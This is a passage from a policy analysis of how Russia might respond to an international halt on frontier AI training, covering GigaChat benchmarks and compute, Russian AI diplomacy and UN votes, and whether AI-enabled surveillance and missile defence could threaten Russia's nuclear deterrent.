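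Benchmarks give a rough numerical estimate of the lag. Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, published with the model of that name in March 2026, reports an average score of 67.6 per cent for the model, slightly above the 64.8 per cent of a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. By July, Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reported an average of 60.1 for the newer model on a harder set of tests, just below the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025. On Sber's own choice of tests, the lag behind DeepSeek fell from about twelve months to about seven.

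Sber released GigaChat 4 in November 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that it scored 80.89 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software errors, and 71.26 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working through a computer's command line. On Terminal-Bench it beat DeepSeek 4.1 but lost to the French Mistral 4 Large. On difficult academic questions it scored 23.91 per cent, against 43.42 for DeepSeek 4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025. These results suggest that Sber is roughly a year behind the American leaders in that kind of programming and further behind in academic knowledge.

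These scores should be treated with some caution. In July Sber reported a score of 42.6 per cent for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on SWE-bench Verified, but the November comparison lists 64.7 per cent. Sber may have used a different test setup or the reasoning version it released in September. Either way, the 22-point difference between two scores listed under the same model name is larger than the improvement Sber reports from GigaChat 3.5 to GigaChat 4.

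Independent measures are less favorable. In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, where users compare answers, and Stanford University placed Russia 28th of 36 countries for the strength of its AI sector. GigaChat also failed some fairly basic tasks in tests by Novaya Gazeta. These results all predate GigaChat 4. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, has said that the sovereign models Sber offers to friendly countries will at first be less capable in some areas than Anthropic's models, Grok or DeepSeek, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*.

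Russian customers also have doubts about Russian models. On Yandex's cloud platform for businesses, Yandex's own models processed 54 per cent of the text in the first half of 2026, and Qwen and DeepSeek together processed about 35 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Use of Chinese models there had grown more than fivefold in a year.

### Why Russia fell behind

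The causes of Russia's lag affect how much it would give up by accepting limits on AI. If sanctions are the main obstacle, the gap could shrink once they end, and the right to build frontier AI might be worth keeping. If the main obstacles would outlast sanctions, Russia would probably stay behind whatever it signed.

The economist Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's lag on weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the concentration of power in a few hands. He recalls the historian Loren Graham telling a Russian audience in 2016, "You want the milk without the cow." On this account, Russia invents things, but people who build companies there cannot be sure of keeping them. Kiselev's best evidence is the success of Russian founders who left. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands, and in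 2025 the company signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power.

China is hard to reconcile with Kiselev's argument that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation. It has such a regime and some of the best AI companies in the world. Kiselev could reply that Chinese entrepreneurs face fiercer competition and have a far larger market than Russian ones, but then institutions would be only part of the explanation.

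People who build Russian models talk more about hardware. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Sber's developers, names the cost of computing as the main limit on models made for Russian. Mironenko adds that Russian companies had not stocked up on accelerators before the war, that foreign firms that rented them out then left, and that high interest rates made investment expensive. He also says that one of Sber's censorship filters was so strict that it made GigaChat unusable.

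Sanctions widened the gap but did not create it. Eighteen months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Carnegie Endowment (2020) concluded that Moscow had "no chance of catching up" with Washington and Beijing, even if it made AI its highest priority, though it thought Russia could lead in certain areas. The Russia Program traces the gap to the end of the Soviet Union, whose microelectronics industry collapsed with it. Russia inherited one of the world's strongest schools of mathematics but not the factories to make chips.

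Gateway House, an Indian think tank, argues that sanctions have made Russia more self-reliant, citing GigaChat, YandexGPT and a Russian AI market worth $6.3 billion in 2025. The market figure is weak evidence of self-reliance because much of what Russians buy is Chinese. GigaChat is better evidence, since Sber trained it under sanctions. Stricter enforcement could still prevent Sber from training a successor, especially if it trained GigaChat on accelerators that arrived before 2026.

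### Where the gap matters less

Military AI is a partial exception. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, finds that Russia is years behind the West in developing AI from the ground up, but is learning to use lethal automation on the battlefield at industrial scale. It uses smuggled components and crude designs. A drone that recognises a vehicle and steers towards it needs a small model on a cheap chip and plenty of combat footage, which Russia has.

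A general halt would not restrict most of this work. The MIRI draft allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a language model with a billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens (word fragments). Models that guide drones are often much smaller. Russia could therefore accept strict limits on frontier AI and keep improving the weapons it uses in Ukraine.

Open-weight models also help Russia, because a company that downloads Qwen or DeepSeek gets the result of a training run it could not have afforded and needs only enough chips to adapt and run the model. Sber recommends running GigaChat 4 on 16 H100s, which is the largest cluster an owner could keep undeclared under the MIRI draft. By building on foreign models, Russia can stay perhaps a year behind the leaders at very low cost, as long as foreign companies keep publishing them.

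### What a general halt would take away

One can estimate the computation behind GigaChat from published figures. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how to correct it. In a model like GigaChat, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and only those count. GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active, and Antipov gives its training target as about 20 trillion tokens. The total is

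6 × (41 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is almost five times the MIRI draft's limit.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 36 billion | 14 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 28 billion | about 11 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 |
| GigaChat 4 | 41 billion | about 20 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 4.9 |

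The figure for GigaChat 3.5 assumes that the previous target Antipov mentions, 11 trillion tokens, was for that model. The estimates leave out later stages of training, so the true totals are probably higher. GigaChat 4 would have been under the limit only if Sber had used about 4 trillion tokens, a fifth of its target.

A general halt on MIRI's terms would therefore stop training that Russia already does. It would have banned all three of these runs, and it would prevent Sber from training a successor as large as GigaChat 4. GigaChat is the only major Russian model that might count as sovereign under the 2026 law, and the one Moscow is proudest of.

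Companies that adapt Chinese models would fare better, though some would have to train less. The draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. For Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, that is about 760 billion tokens, enough to improve its Russian considerably. Yandex might exceed the limit. If training Alice AI from scratch would have taken as much computation as GigaChat 4, a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the limit.

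Russia would give up much less under the halt than the leaders would. Training GigaChat 4 on 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would take 142 days. The xAI campus outside Memphis could power about 900,000 H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each one and its cooling, and could train the same model in less than four hours. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, most of those extra chips would be useless for training new models, and a Russian laboratory with 1,000 H100s could complete the largest permitted run in a month. The leaders would keep their existing lead, but they could no longer train new models that were too big for Russia to train.

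Russia might object more to inspection than to the limit on training. MSU-270 has about 100 accelerators, well above the threshold for declaring a cluster, and the university lets only its own staff use it. Sber's data centres would have to be declared too. Inspectors who recorded the chips there could learn which had come through the grey market, and perhaps who had supplied them. Russia might ask for an amnesty for chips it already had, and the founders would give up little by granting it if the smuggling had mostly stopped.

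The value of 4 for Russia's freedom to develop frontier AI may therefore be somewhat low under a general halt. Most of what Russia would give up is something it only hopes to build, but it would also have to stop a working programme that produced three large models in about a year and would be hard to restart if its engineers left. Even so, Russia would keep GigaChat 4 and every Chinese model it had downloaded, and none of its foreign competitors could release anything much better.

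A holders' agreement would hurt Russia more. The holders would continue their own training runs but would have to stop publishing the weights of their best models, because otherwise anyone could download them and the ban on other states would be pointless. Russia would then lose the cheap foreign models that have kept it within about a year of the leaders, and the gap would start to grow again.

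## What Russia has said and done in AI diplomacy

Russia's record, as well as its interests, can help predict what it would accept. Since 2017 Putin has spoken repeatedly about who should control AI. Russian diplomats have voted on a series of UN texts about AI and taken part in more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons. Russia may dislike limits on AI, or it may dislike being left out when others write them, and much of its record fits either explanation. If it objects to being left out, the founders of an agreement could include it, but that would not make it more willing to accept limits it dislikes.

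### Putin on who should control AI

In September 2017 Putin told an audience of Russian pupils and students that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should hold a monopoly, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it shares its nuclear technology. People who quote the first remark to show that Russia wants to win the AI race often leave this out. The offer to share was less generous than it sounds, because Russia exports reactors but not warheads.

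Putin has returned to the subject of monopoly several times. In November 2023 he warned that the West must not gain one in AI and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). A year later, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting where he answers questions from foreign-policy specialists, he compared AI with nuclear technology, which is useful in medicine, farming and transport but also produced the bomb. According to E-wave Tokyo's translation of the transcript, he also said Russia needed AI because unemployment was 2.4 per cent and workers were scarce, and he hoped technology would fill the gap. Existing models could do some of that work even under a general halt to AI development.

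Putin made his most direct appeal for limits at Valdai on 1 October 2026, when he called the limits on using AI in security "a question of humanity's survival". According to Life.ru, a news site that receives state funding, he said that AI makes weapons more effective and wars more destructive, and he asked for an honest professional discussion between countries. Life.ru separately reported that he wanted the world to leave final decisions to humans and to agree on common rules in advance, because the technology is developing too fast for anyone to predict its consequences.

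These proposals concern how armies and governments use AI, and none would cap the size of a training run or put inspectors in a data centre. A country can support human control of weapons and still train the largest model it can afford, so the speech is weak evidence of whether Putin would accept the kind of agreement MIRI proposes. He also said that technical progress cannot be stopped, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Taken literally, that would rule out a general halt. But politicians often say this before asking for regulation, and Putin might think differently if the two leading countries had already agreed to stop.

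Three days after Putin's speech at Valdai, Kommersant suggested that Russia was not ready for serious limits on its own military AI. The remark, in an article about a new White House body on AI risks, appears to be the newspaper's own judgement. Such a statement from Putin would matter a great deal, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta's point-by-point summary of what he said at Valdai does not include one. The remark is therefore poor evidence of official policy, although Kommersant may well have judged the government's position correctly.

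In making his appeal, Putin recalled that Russia had been behind the Hague Convention, which first set out the rules of war, and said the time had come to discuss such rules again, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Nicholas II's government called for the 1899 Hague conference partly because Austria-Hungary was planning to adopt quick-firing field guns, which Russia could not easily afford to match. The tsar's ministers hoped for a freeze on armaments. The conference rejected a freeze but agreed on laws of war and a court of arbitration. Russia has therefore proposed a general halt before, when, as now, it was falling behind in an expensive technology. It did so without being offered a payment, but it was also one of the great powers that would have written the terms.

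Two other passages in the Valdai speech suggest why Putin might hesitate. He asked how states could protect their sovereignty in a digital world without cutting themselves off from progress or falling behind. He also blamed the Soviet Union's troubles partly on blind trust in Western partners and in "gentlemen's agreements". That view should lead him to prefer detailed, verifiable commitments to vague promises, but verifying AI commitments would raise his concerns about sovereignty and secrecy.

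He sounded less cautious eight weeks later, on 26 November, at Sberbank's annual AI conference. He said Russia should protect the state, its infrastructure and its citizens but avoid excessive bans, according to Vesti. He also wanted Russia to define clearly what AI may not do without a human, and insisted that AI must never be used against Russia's interests, according to two Life.ru reports. He was talking to Russian developers about Russian law, so this did not contradict his call for international rules. Both positions would suit Russia, since international limits on military use would restrain its rivals' armed forces and light regulation at home would let Sber keep developing its models.

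The Russian state is meanwhile preparing to use AI for defence. In December 2025 Putin and his Security Council, the body of senior officials that advises him, discussed further measures to develop AI for national security, according to the OECD's *Russia Discusses AI Development for National Defense* (2025), a machine-written summary of news reports. Putin's call for limits could still be sincere. The United States and the Soviet Union built missiles throughout their negotiations on limiting them, and each expected a larger arsenal to improve its bargaining position. But these preparations suggest that Russia will not hold back while it waits for others to agree.

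### Complaints about being left out

Other Russian officials have complained more openly about who controls AI. In October 2026 Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, criticised the Trump administration's decision to call AI "super intelligence". He saw it as a departure from the principle that humans should control important decisions, and as part of an American effort to win the AI race. As a result, he said, technology and resources were concentrating in a narrow circle of states and corporations, "illegitimate" sanctions were becoming normal and the digital divide was widening. The phrase "narrow circle" is from a paraphrase in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), so Alimov's exact words may have been different. A serious distortion is unlikely, because Sputnik is state-owned and was interviewing a friendly official.

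Alimov's complaint would apply even more strongly to a holders' agreement, which would make the narrow circle a legal category. A general halt would address only part of his complaint, because Russia would still be under sanctions and short of chips. Access to the technology would satisfy him most directly.

The historian Andrei Sidorov drew a different conclusion when he discussed the September talks between Trump and Xi on the state news service Vesti. He said the United States and China were talking to each other because they lead in AI, and that "unfortunately" they were not inviting anyone else for now. He accepted that countries earn a place in the talks through their AI capability, and he urged Russia's political parties to make AI a priority. Sidorov speaks for himself, though state television rarely airs views the government dislikes.

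If Putin's advisers reason as Sidorov does, the right to develop frontier AI matters more to Russia than its chance of success would suggest, because the right also gives it a claim to be heard later. By signing away the right, Russia would lose the qualification that Sidorov thinks it needs. The founders could reduce this loss by giving Russia a seat that does not depend on capability, such as the permanent council seat discussed earlier.

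Russia was absent from AI diplomacy before Washington and Beijing began their dialogue. The Netherlands left it out of the first summit on responsible military AI in February 2023, which China attended. Britain did not invite it to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China and the United States both signed a joint declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The host governments objected to the war in Ukraine, not to Russia's views on AI.

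### Votes in the General Assembly

Russia has voted against nearly every text on military AI put to a vote in the UN General Assembly. It cannot claim to be excluded there, since every UN member has a vote.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons (resolution 78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against | For |
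| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons (79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | For |
| December 2024 | Military AI in general (79/239) | 159 | 2 | 5 | Against | For |
| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command (committee vote) | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against | Against |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| February 2026 | Members of the UN scientific panel on AI | 117 | 2 | 2 | For | Against |

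General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the first three imposed no limits. Resolution 79/239 affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Fear of restrictions is a weak explanation for Russia's vote. Russia may have objected more to who drafted the resolution. The Netherlands and South Korea wrote it after hosting the first two summits on responsible military AI, and Russia was not invited to either.

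Russia had a more practical reason to oppose the resolutions on autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/62 set up consultations in New York, where the General Assembly can decide by majority. Russia wanted the subject to stay in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Moving the talks would have taken away Russia's power to block a text, even if nobody had yet proposed a ban.

The vote on AI in nuclear command dealt most directly with the danger that would lead Russia to want an agreement. The text urged nuclear powers to keep humans in control of their weapons. Russia and the United States both opposed it, and a year later both were reportedly discussing the subject with China. Nuclear powers often resist instructions about their arsenals from states that have none, so Russia and the United States may have opposed the text because they prefer to settle the matter with other nuclear powers.

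China did not join Russia in voting against any of the three resolutions of 2023 and 2024. This shows that Russia is willing to vote differently from its main partner on military AI, at least when nothing important depends on the result. It does not show that Russia would defy China on a treaty, because there is no sign that China asked for Russia's vote.

The scientific panel is the main exception to Russia's opposition. Its 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but cannot impose restrictions. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointment of its members six months later. By voting in favour, Russia could support the UN's role in AI and leave the United States almost alone in opposition, without accepting any limits on its own AI.

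Russia had been less cooperative in September 2024, when the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of goals whose annex on digital policy called for the panel. At the last moment Russia proposed an amendment saying that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the pact without a vote. Russia later took part in the process it had tried to limit. The founders of an AI agreement might likewise see Russia object late on grounds of sovereignty, lose, and then accept a text that requires little.

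### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are the best test of how Russia behaves when it has the same rights as every other participant. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2014, its members began discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The group makes decisions by consensus.

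Russia has consistently argued that existing international humanitarian law, which already forbids attacks on civilians, is enough to govern autonomous weapons. It defines these weapons narrowly, as fully autonomous systems that do not yet exist, which excludes its current drones from the discussion. It also argues that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths. It accepts the principle of human control but wants each state to decide how to apply it. A government could hold all these positions in good faith, but each also protects weapons that Russia is building or already using.

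Russia has also used procedure to the same end. At the review conference of December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia and other military powers prevented it. In March 2022, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let the group adopt its agenda, citing travel restrictions on its experts, so the delegates had to continue informally. Russia was defending its weapons, but it was also willing to hold up the meeting over a grievance unrelated to AI.

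Russia shared responsibility for the slow progress with India, Israel and the United States, which also resisted a treaty, so it seldom had to block one alone. Under a consensus rule, a state can stay silent while others object, which makes it hard to tell how firm its own opposition is.

On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Washington had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. Russia could have blocked the decision but chose not to. It gave up very little, because it can still object to the text in 2028 or insist that the rules be voluntary.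 But it did move away from the old position that no new rules were needed, even while fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show that equal treatment alone does not make Russia accept limits. Russia may be more willing to accept limits on frontier AI, where it has less to lose. Binding rules on autonomous weapons would constrain something Russia does well, while a cap on training runs would mostly constrain the United States and China. Russia is behind in frontier AI in 2026, as it was in quick-firing guns in 1898, when the tsar's government wanted a freeze on them.

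### The summit of three in Shenzhen

Two days before the Geneva decision, Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting between the leaders of Russia, the United States and China. Trump said his goal was denuclearisation. Lower-level negotiators had focused more narrowly on guardrails for AI in nuclear command, including a possible joint commitment to restrict its use, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which relayed a South China Morning Post report eight days before the summit. They had largely dropped Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons from the agenda because agreement was unlikely. China preferred Russia and the United States to discuss the war in Ukraine directly.

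Such a commitment would have been new for Russia. The United States, Britain and France had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, was party to neither statement.

The summit produced a short declaration without the commitment. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points:

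1. As permanent members of the Security Council, the three countries will work to reform the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. They consider state consent and the immunity of state officials to be of paramount importance, and the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and they will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

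The declaration does not mention AI. As Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, it also sets no date for the dialogue and proposes no arms reductions. The absence of AI from the declaration does not show that Russia refused the reported plan on nuclear command. None of the three governments has explained what happened to the plan. Any of them could have removed it, and Trump had spoken against global AI rules at the same gathering. The newspaper's sources may also have overstated how far the talks had got.

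AI could still come up in the nuclear-risk dialogue. Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*, suggests the United States, China and Russia could discuss crisis communication, nuclear doctrine and the dangers of new technologies. She thinks this is more achievable than arms reductions, because China has long refused to negotiate limits on its arsenal, which is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. She sees the real test as whether the dialogue takes place and produces anything concrete.

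Glaser concludes that Putin gained legitimacy and visibility. Despite the war in Ukraine, Trump and Xi treated him as the leader of a major power with a proper role in world affairs. The clause on officials' immunity also suited him personally, since the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2023. He made no significant concession in return, promising only to talk about nuclear risks, which Russia has often said it wants to do, and to increase fuel production.

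Trump and Xi also met without Putin in Shenzhen and agreed on minimum guardrails for AI. Putin had a part in three-way talks on nuclear weapons during the same visit because of Russia's arsenal, but he was left out of the AI talks because Russia's AI sector is weak. On the day of the summit, he said that AI should develop without creating threats to security, according to a summary published by RT.

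The use of AI in nuclear command is both a nuclear and an AI issue, and it is the one AI topic on which the United States and China need Russia. A pledge between those two countries leaves out Russia's nuclear arsenal, one of the two largest. The topic also gives Russia a way into AI diplomacy that does not depend on having good models. If the dialogue reaches this topic, Russia may try to widen the discussion to other military uses of AI. The founders of a frontier AI agreement could give Russia an equal role in rules on nuclear command while they settled training limits in a separate forum. Russia might not be satisfied with that division for long, but it would lose its equal role if it walked out.

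### Limits or exclusion

Comparing the cases helps to separate Russia's two possible objections.

| Case | Russia's place | Real limits on Russia? | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation | Equal member | No | Joined quickly |
| UN scientific panel | Equal vote | No | Voted in favour |
| Shenzhen declaration | One of three | No | Signed on to it |
| Resolution 79/239 on military AI | Equal vote, but others wrote the text after meeting without it | No | Voted against |
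| Geneva talks | Equal, with power to block | Possible | Resisted binding rules, then let drafting begin |
| US–China AI dialogue | Absent | None so far | Officials and commentators complained |

Russia joins AI agreements when it is included and the text demands little. It complained about the US–China dialogue and voted against resolution 79/239, although neither restricted it, so it resents exclusion whatever the content. In Geneva it was a full participant and still resisted limits, so exclusion cannot be its only objection. The table has no case in which Russia was an equal founder of rules that limited its rivals more than itself. It would be in that position under a general halt if it had a council seat. The nearest precedents are the nuclear treaties it negotiated and signed with Washington.

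Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council, but it does not always want AI handled there. When Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, the Russian delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject at all. Russia wanted experts to study it elsewhere first. It may have been reacting to a British initiative, or it may have preferred that no UN body with the power to issue binding decisions take up AI. In either case, the founders should not assume that Moscow would welcome an agreement just because it gave the Security Council a role.

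Russia's official statements are a poor guide to what it will do when the stakes are high. In the weeks before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its officials repeatedly denied any plan to do so. Putin also faces little risk at home if he reverses himself, because the state controls the main news media. This makes his promises less reliable, but his complaints are also less of an obstacle to an agreement, since he could denounce a narrow group of AI powers and join it a month later.

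Russia has objected to an AI monopoly since 2017, before it was under its present sanctions and when its AI companies were in a much better position, so the objection is probably more than a response to recent events. Its votes in near-isolation are also informative. Russia loses some goodwill among the African and Asian governments it courts when it votes with only North Korea, and it accepted that loss over a resolution with no practical effect. Putin's line about the survival of humanity deserves less weight because he risked nothing by saying it and it didn't commit him to any action.

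Russia could make its position clearer by taking a step that would be inconvenient for it if it were insincere. It could match the other nuclear powers' pledges to keep humans in control of launch decisions, without waiting for a three-way deal. It could also propose a specific limit on training that would apply to Sber, or offer to let foreign experts visit a Russian data centre if the Americans and Chinese opened theirs. The founders could, without waiting for such an offer, privately propose to Moscow a general halt with equal inspection rights. In private, Russia could accept without appearing to give way and would gain little from refusing for show.

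## Whether other states' frontier AI threatens Russia's nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons keep Russia safe from the United States, even though Russia is far weaker in most respects. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but Washington can do little to coerce Moscow on any issue over which Moscow would risk nuclear war, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. North Korea is a more extreme case. The United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times as wealthy, but they still cannot make its government do what it strongly opposes.

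Russia can tolerate a lesser AI status if its nuclear weapons will keep protecting it whatever AI other states build. But if AI could make those weapons useless, Russia needs a general halt to frontier AI development, or at least enough say in an agreement to restrain the states that keep frontier AI.

### Russia's forces since New START expired

A second-strike capability requires that some weapons survive an attack and that someone can still order their use. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads. About 1,770 of them are deployed, roughly as many as the United States has deployed, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Russia's long-range missiles fall into three groups, based on figures in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

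| Missiles | Launchers | Warheads assigned | Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In silos | 126 | 534 | Thick concrete, and the ability to launch within minutes | Every position is known |
| On trucks | 198 | 558 | Movement and concealment | Easy to destroy once found |
| On 13 submarines | 208 | 928 | The ocean | Easy to find in port |

Russia also has long-range bombers, which are probably the weakest part of the force. In 2025 Ukraine, which has neither nuclear weapons nor frontier AI of its own, smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers at their airfields.

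Satellites and radars are meant to warn Moscow of an attack in time to launch its silo missiles before they are hit. Russia also has a few Sirena-M rockets that carry no warheads and would transmit launch codes if normal communications failed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation even if the leadership is dead.

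New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, expired in February 2026. Russian officials said they would keep to those limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended in August, Kommersant reported that Washington still wanted a better agreement that included China, and that there was no dialogue.

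Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Russia's military allies expressed regret that nobody had accepted its offer to keep New START's limits (Sputnik, 2026, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*). Eight days later, the Shenzhen summit produced a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but no limits.

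The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated in 2025 that, without a treaty, Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. Loading the extra warheads would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles. Adding warheads would be a poor response to better surveillance, because a launcher with more warheads is no harder to find. Russia would gain more from extra launchers, decoys and submarines, but its modernisation programme is already running late.

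### Finding mobile launchers and submarines

A disarming first strike would have to destroy nearly all of Russia's nuclear weapons at about the same time. An attacker already knows where the silos are, so AI would help mainly in finding hidden weapons.

Mobile launchers travel at night or under cloud and shelter in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Machine learning could sort through them and narrow down where the launchers might be. In the unclassified studies that Winter-Levy describes, the attacker then bombards the remaining area with nuclear warheads.

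The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher depends on how recently the attacker saw it. For a rough estimate, suppose a launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. If the attacker last saw the launcher 30 minutes before the warheads arrive, it could be anywhere within 25 kilometres, an area of about 1,960 square kilometres that would take about 70 warheads to cover. If the delay is only 10 minutes, the area shrinks to about 220 square kilometres and 8 warheads are enough. At 8 warheads per launcher, attacking all 198 launchers would take about 1,600 warheads, nearly the whole deployed American arsenal.

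Russia could reverse much of that gain without advanced technology. Doubling a launcher's speed would quadruple the area an attacker had to bombard and raise the number of warheads needed from 8 to about 31. The attacker would also have to use as many warheads on each convincing decoy as on a real launcher. However, launchers are hard to find only after they leave their bases, so a surprise attack in peacetime would be easier than these figures suggest. An attacker that could track launchers continuously and correct its missiles' aim in flight would not need to bombard the whole area.

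Submarines are harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound becomes distorted over long distances, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects large groups of satellites to detect submarines both by their surface wakes and with laser light that can reach 200 metres down in clear weather. The satellites would find submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow them.

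The number of drones would be enormous, and many would have to operate in waters that Russia defends. Russian submarines generally stay close to home, where Russia can protect them with its own sensors. Russia could also jam the drones or mislead them with recordings of submarines. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, mentions the stranger option of putting missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could follow.

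Moscow has some historical reason to worry. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Today, a single newer Russian submarine that escaped an attack could be carrying 96 warheads.

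### Missile defence and cheaper weapons research

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every Russian weapon, because it could shoot down a few surviving missiles. The defences would have about half an hour to detect the missiles, predict their paths, separate warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, which travel at around twenty times the speed of sound. AI could help with the first three tasks. The attacker would still need many interceptors, and a decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

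Missile defence becomes more dangerous to Russia when combined with a first strike. The table starts with Russia's 1,770 deployed warheads and assumes Russia launches none before the attack lands.

| Share destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Arriving if defences stop half | Arriving if defences stop 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 177 | 89 | 18 |
| 99 per cent | 18 | 9 | 2 |
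| 99.9 per cent | 2 | 1 | Probably none |

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors affordable. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, so the leading state could build these systems faster than a lagging state could build missiles. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage.

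That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, though. A tenfold fall would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile. Pimpale's figures suggest that even a tenfold fall would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

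Access to good AI would also lower the lagging state's costs. Russia downloads Chinese models that are perhaps a year behind the leading ones. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a much wider gap than the present one, or an agreement that cuts off Russia's supply of foreign models.

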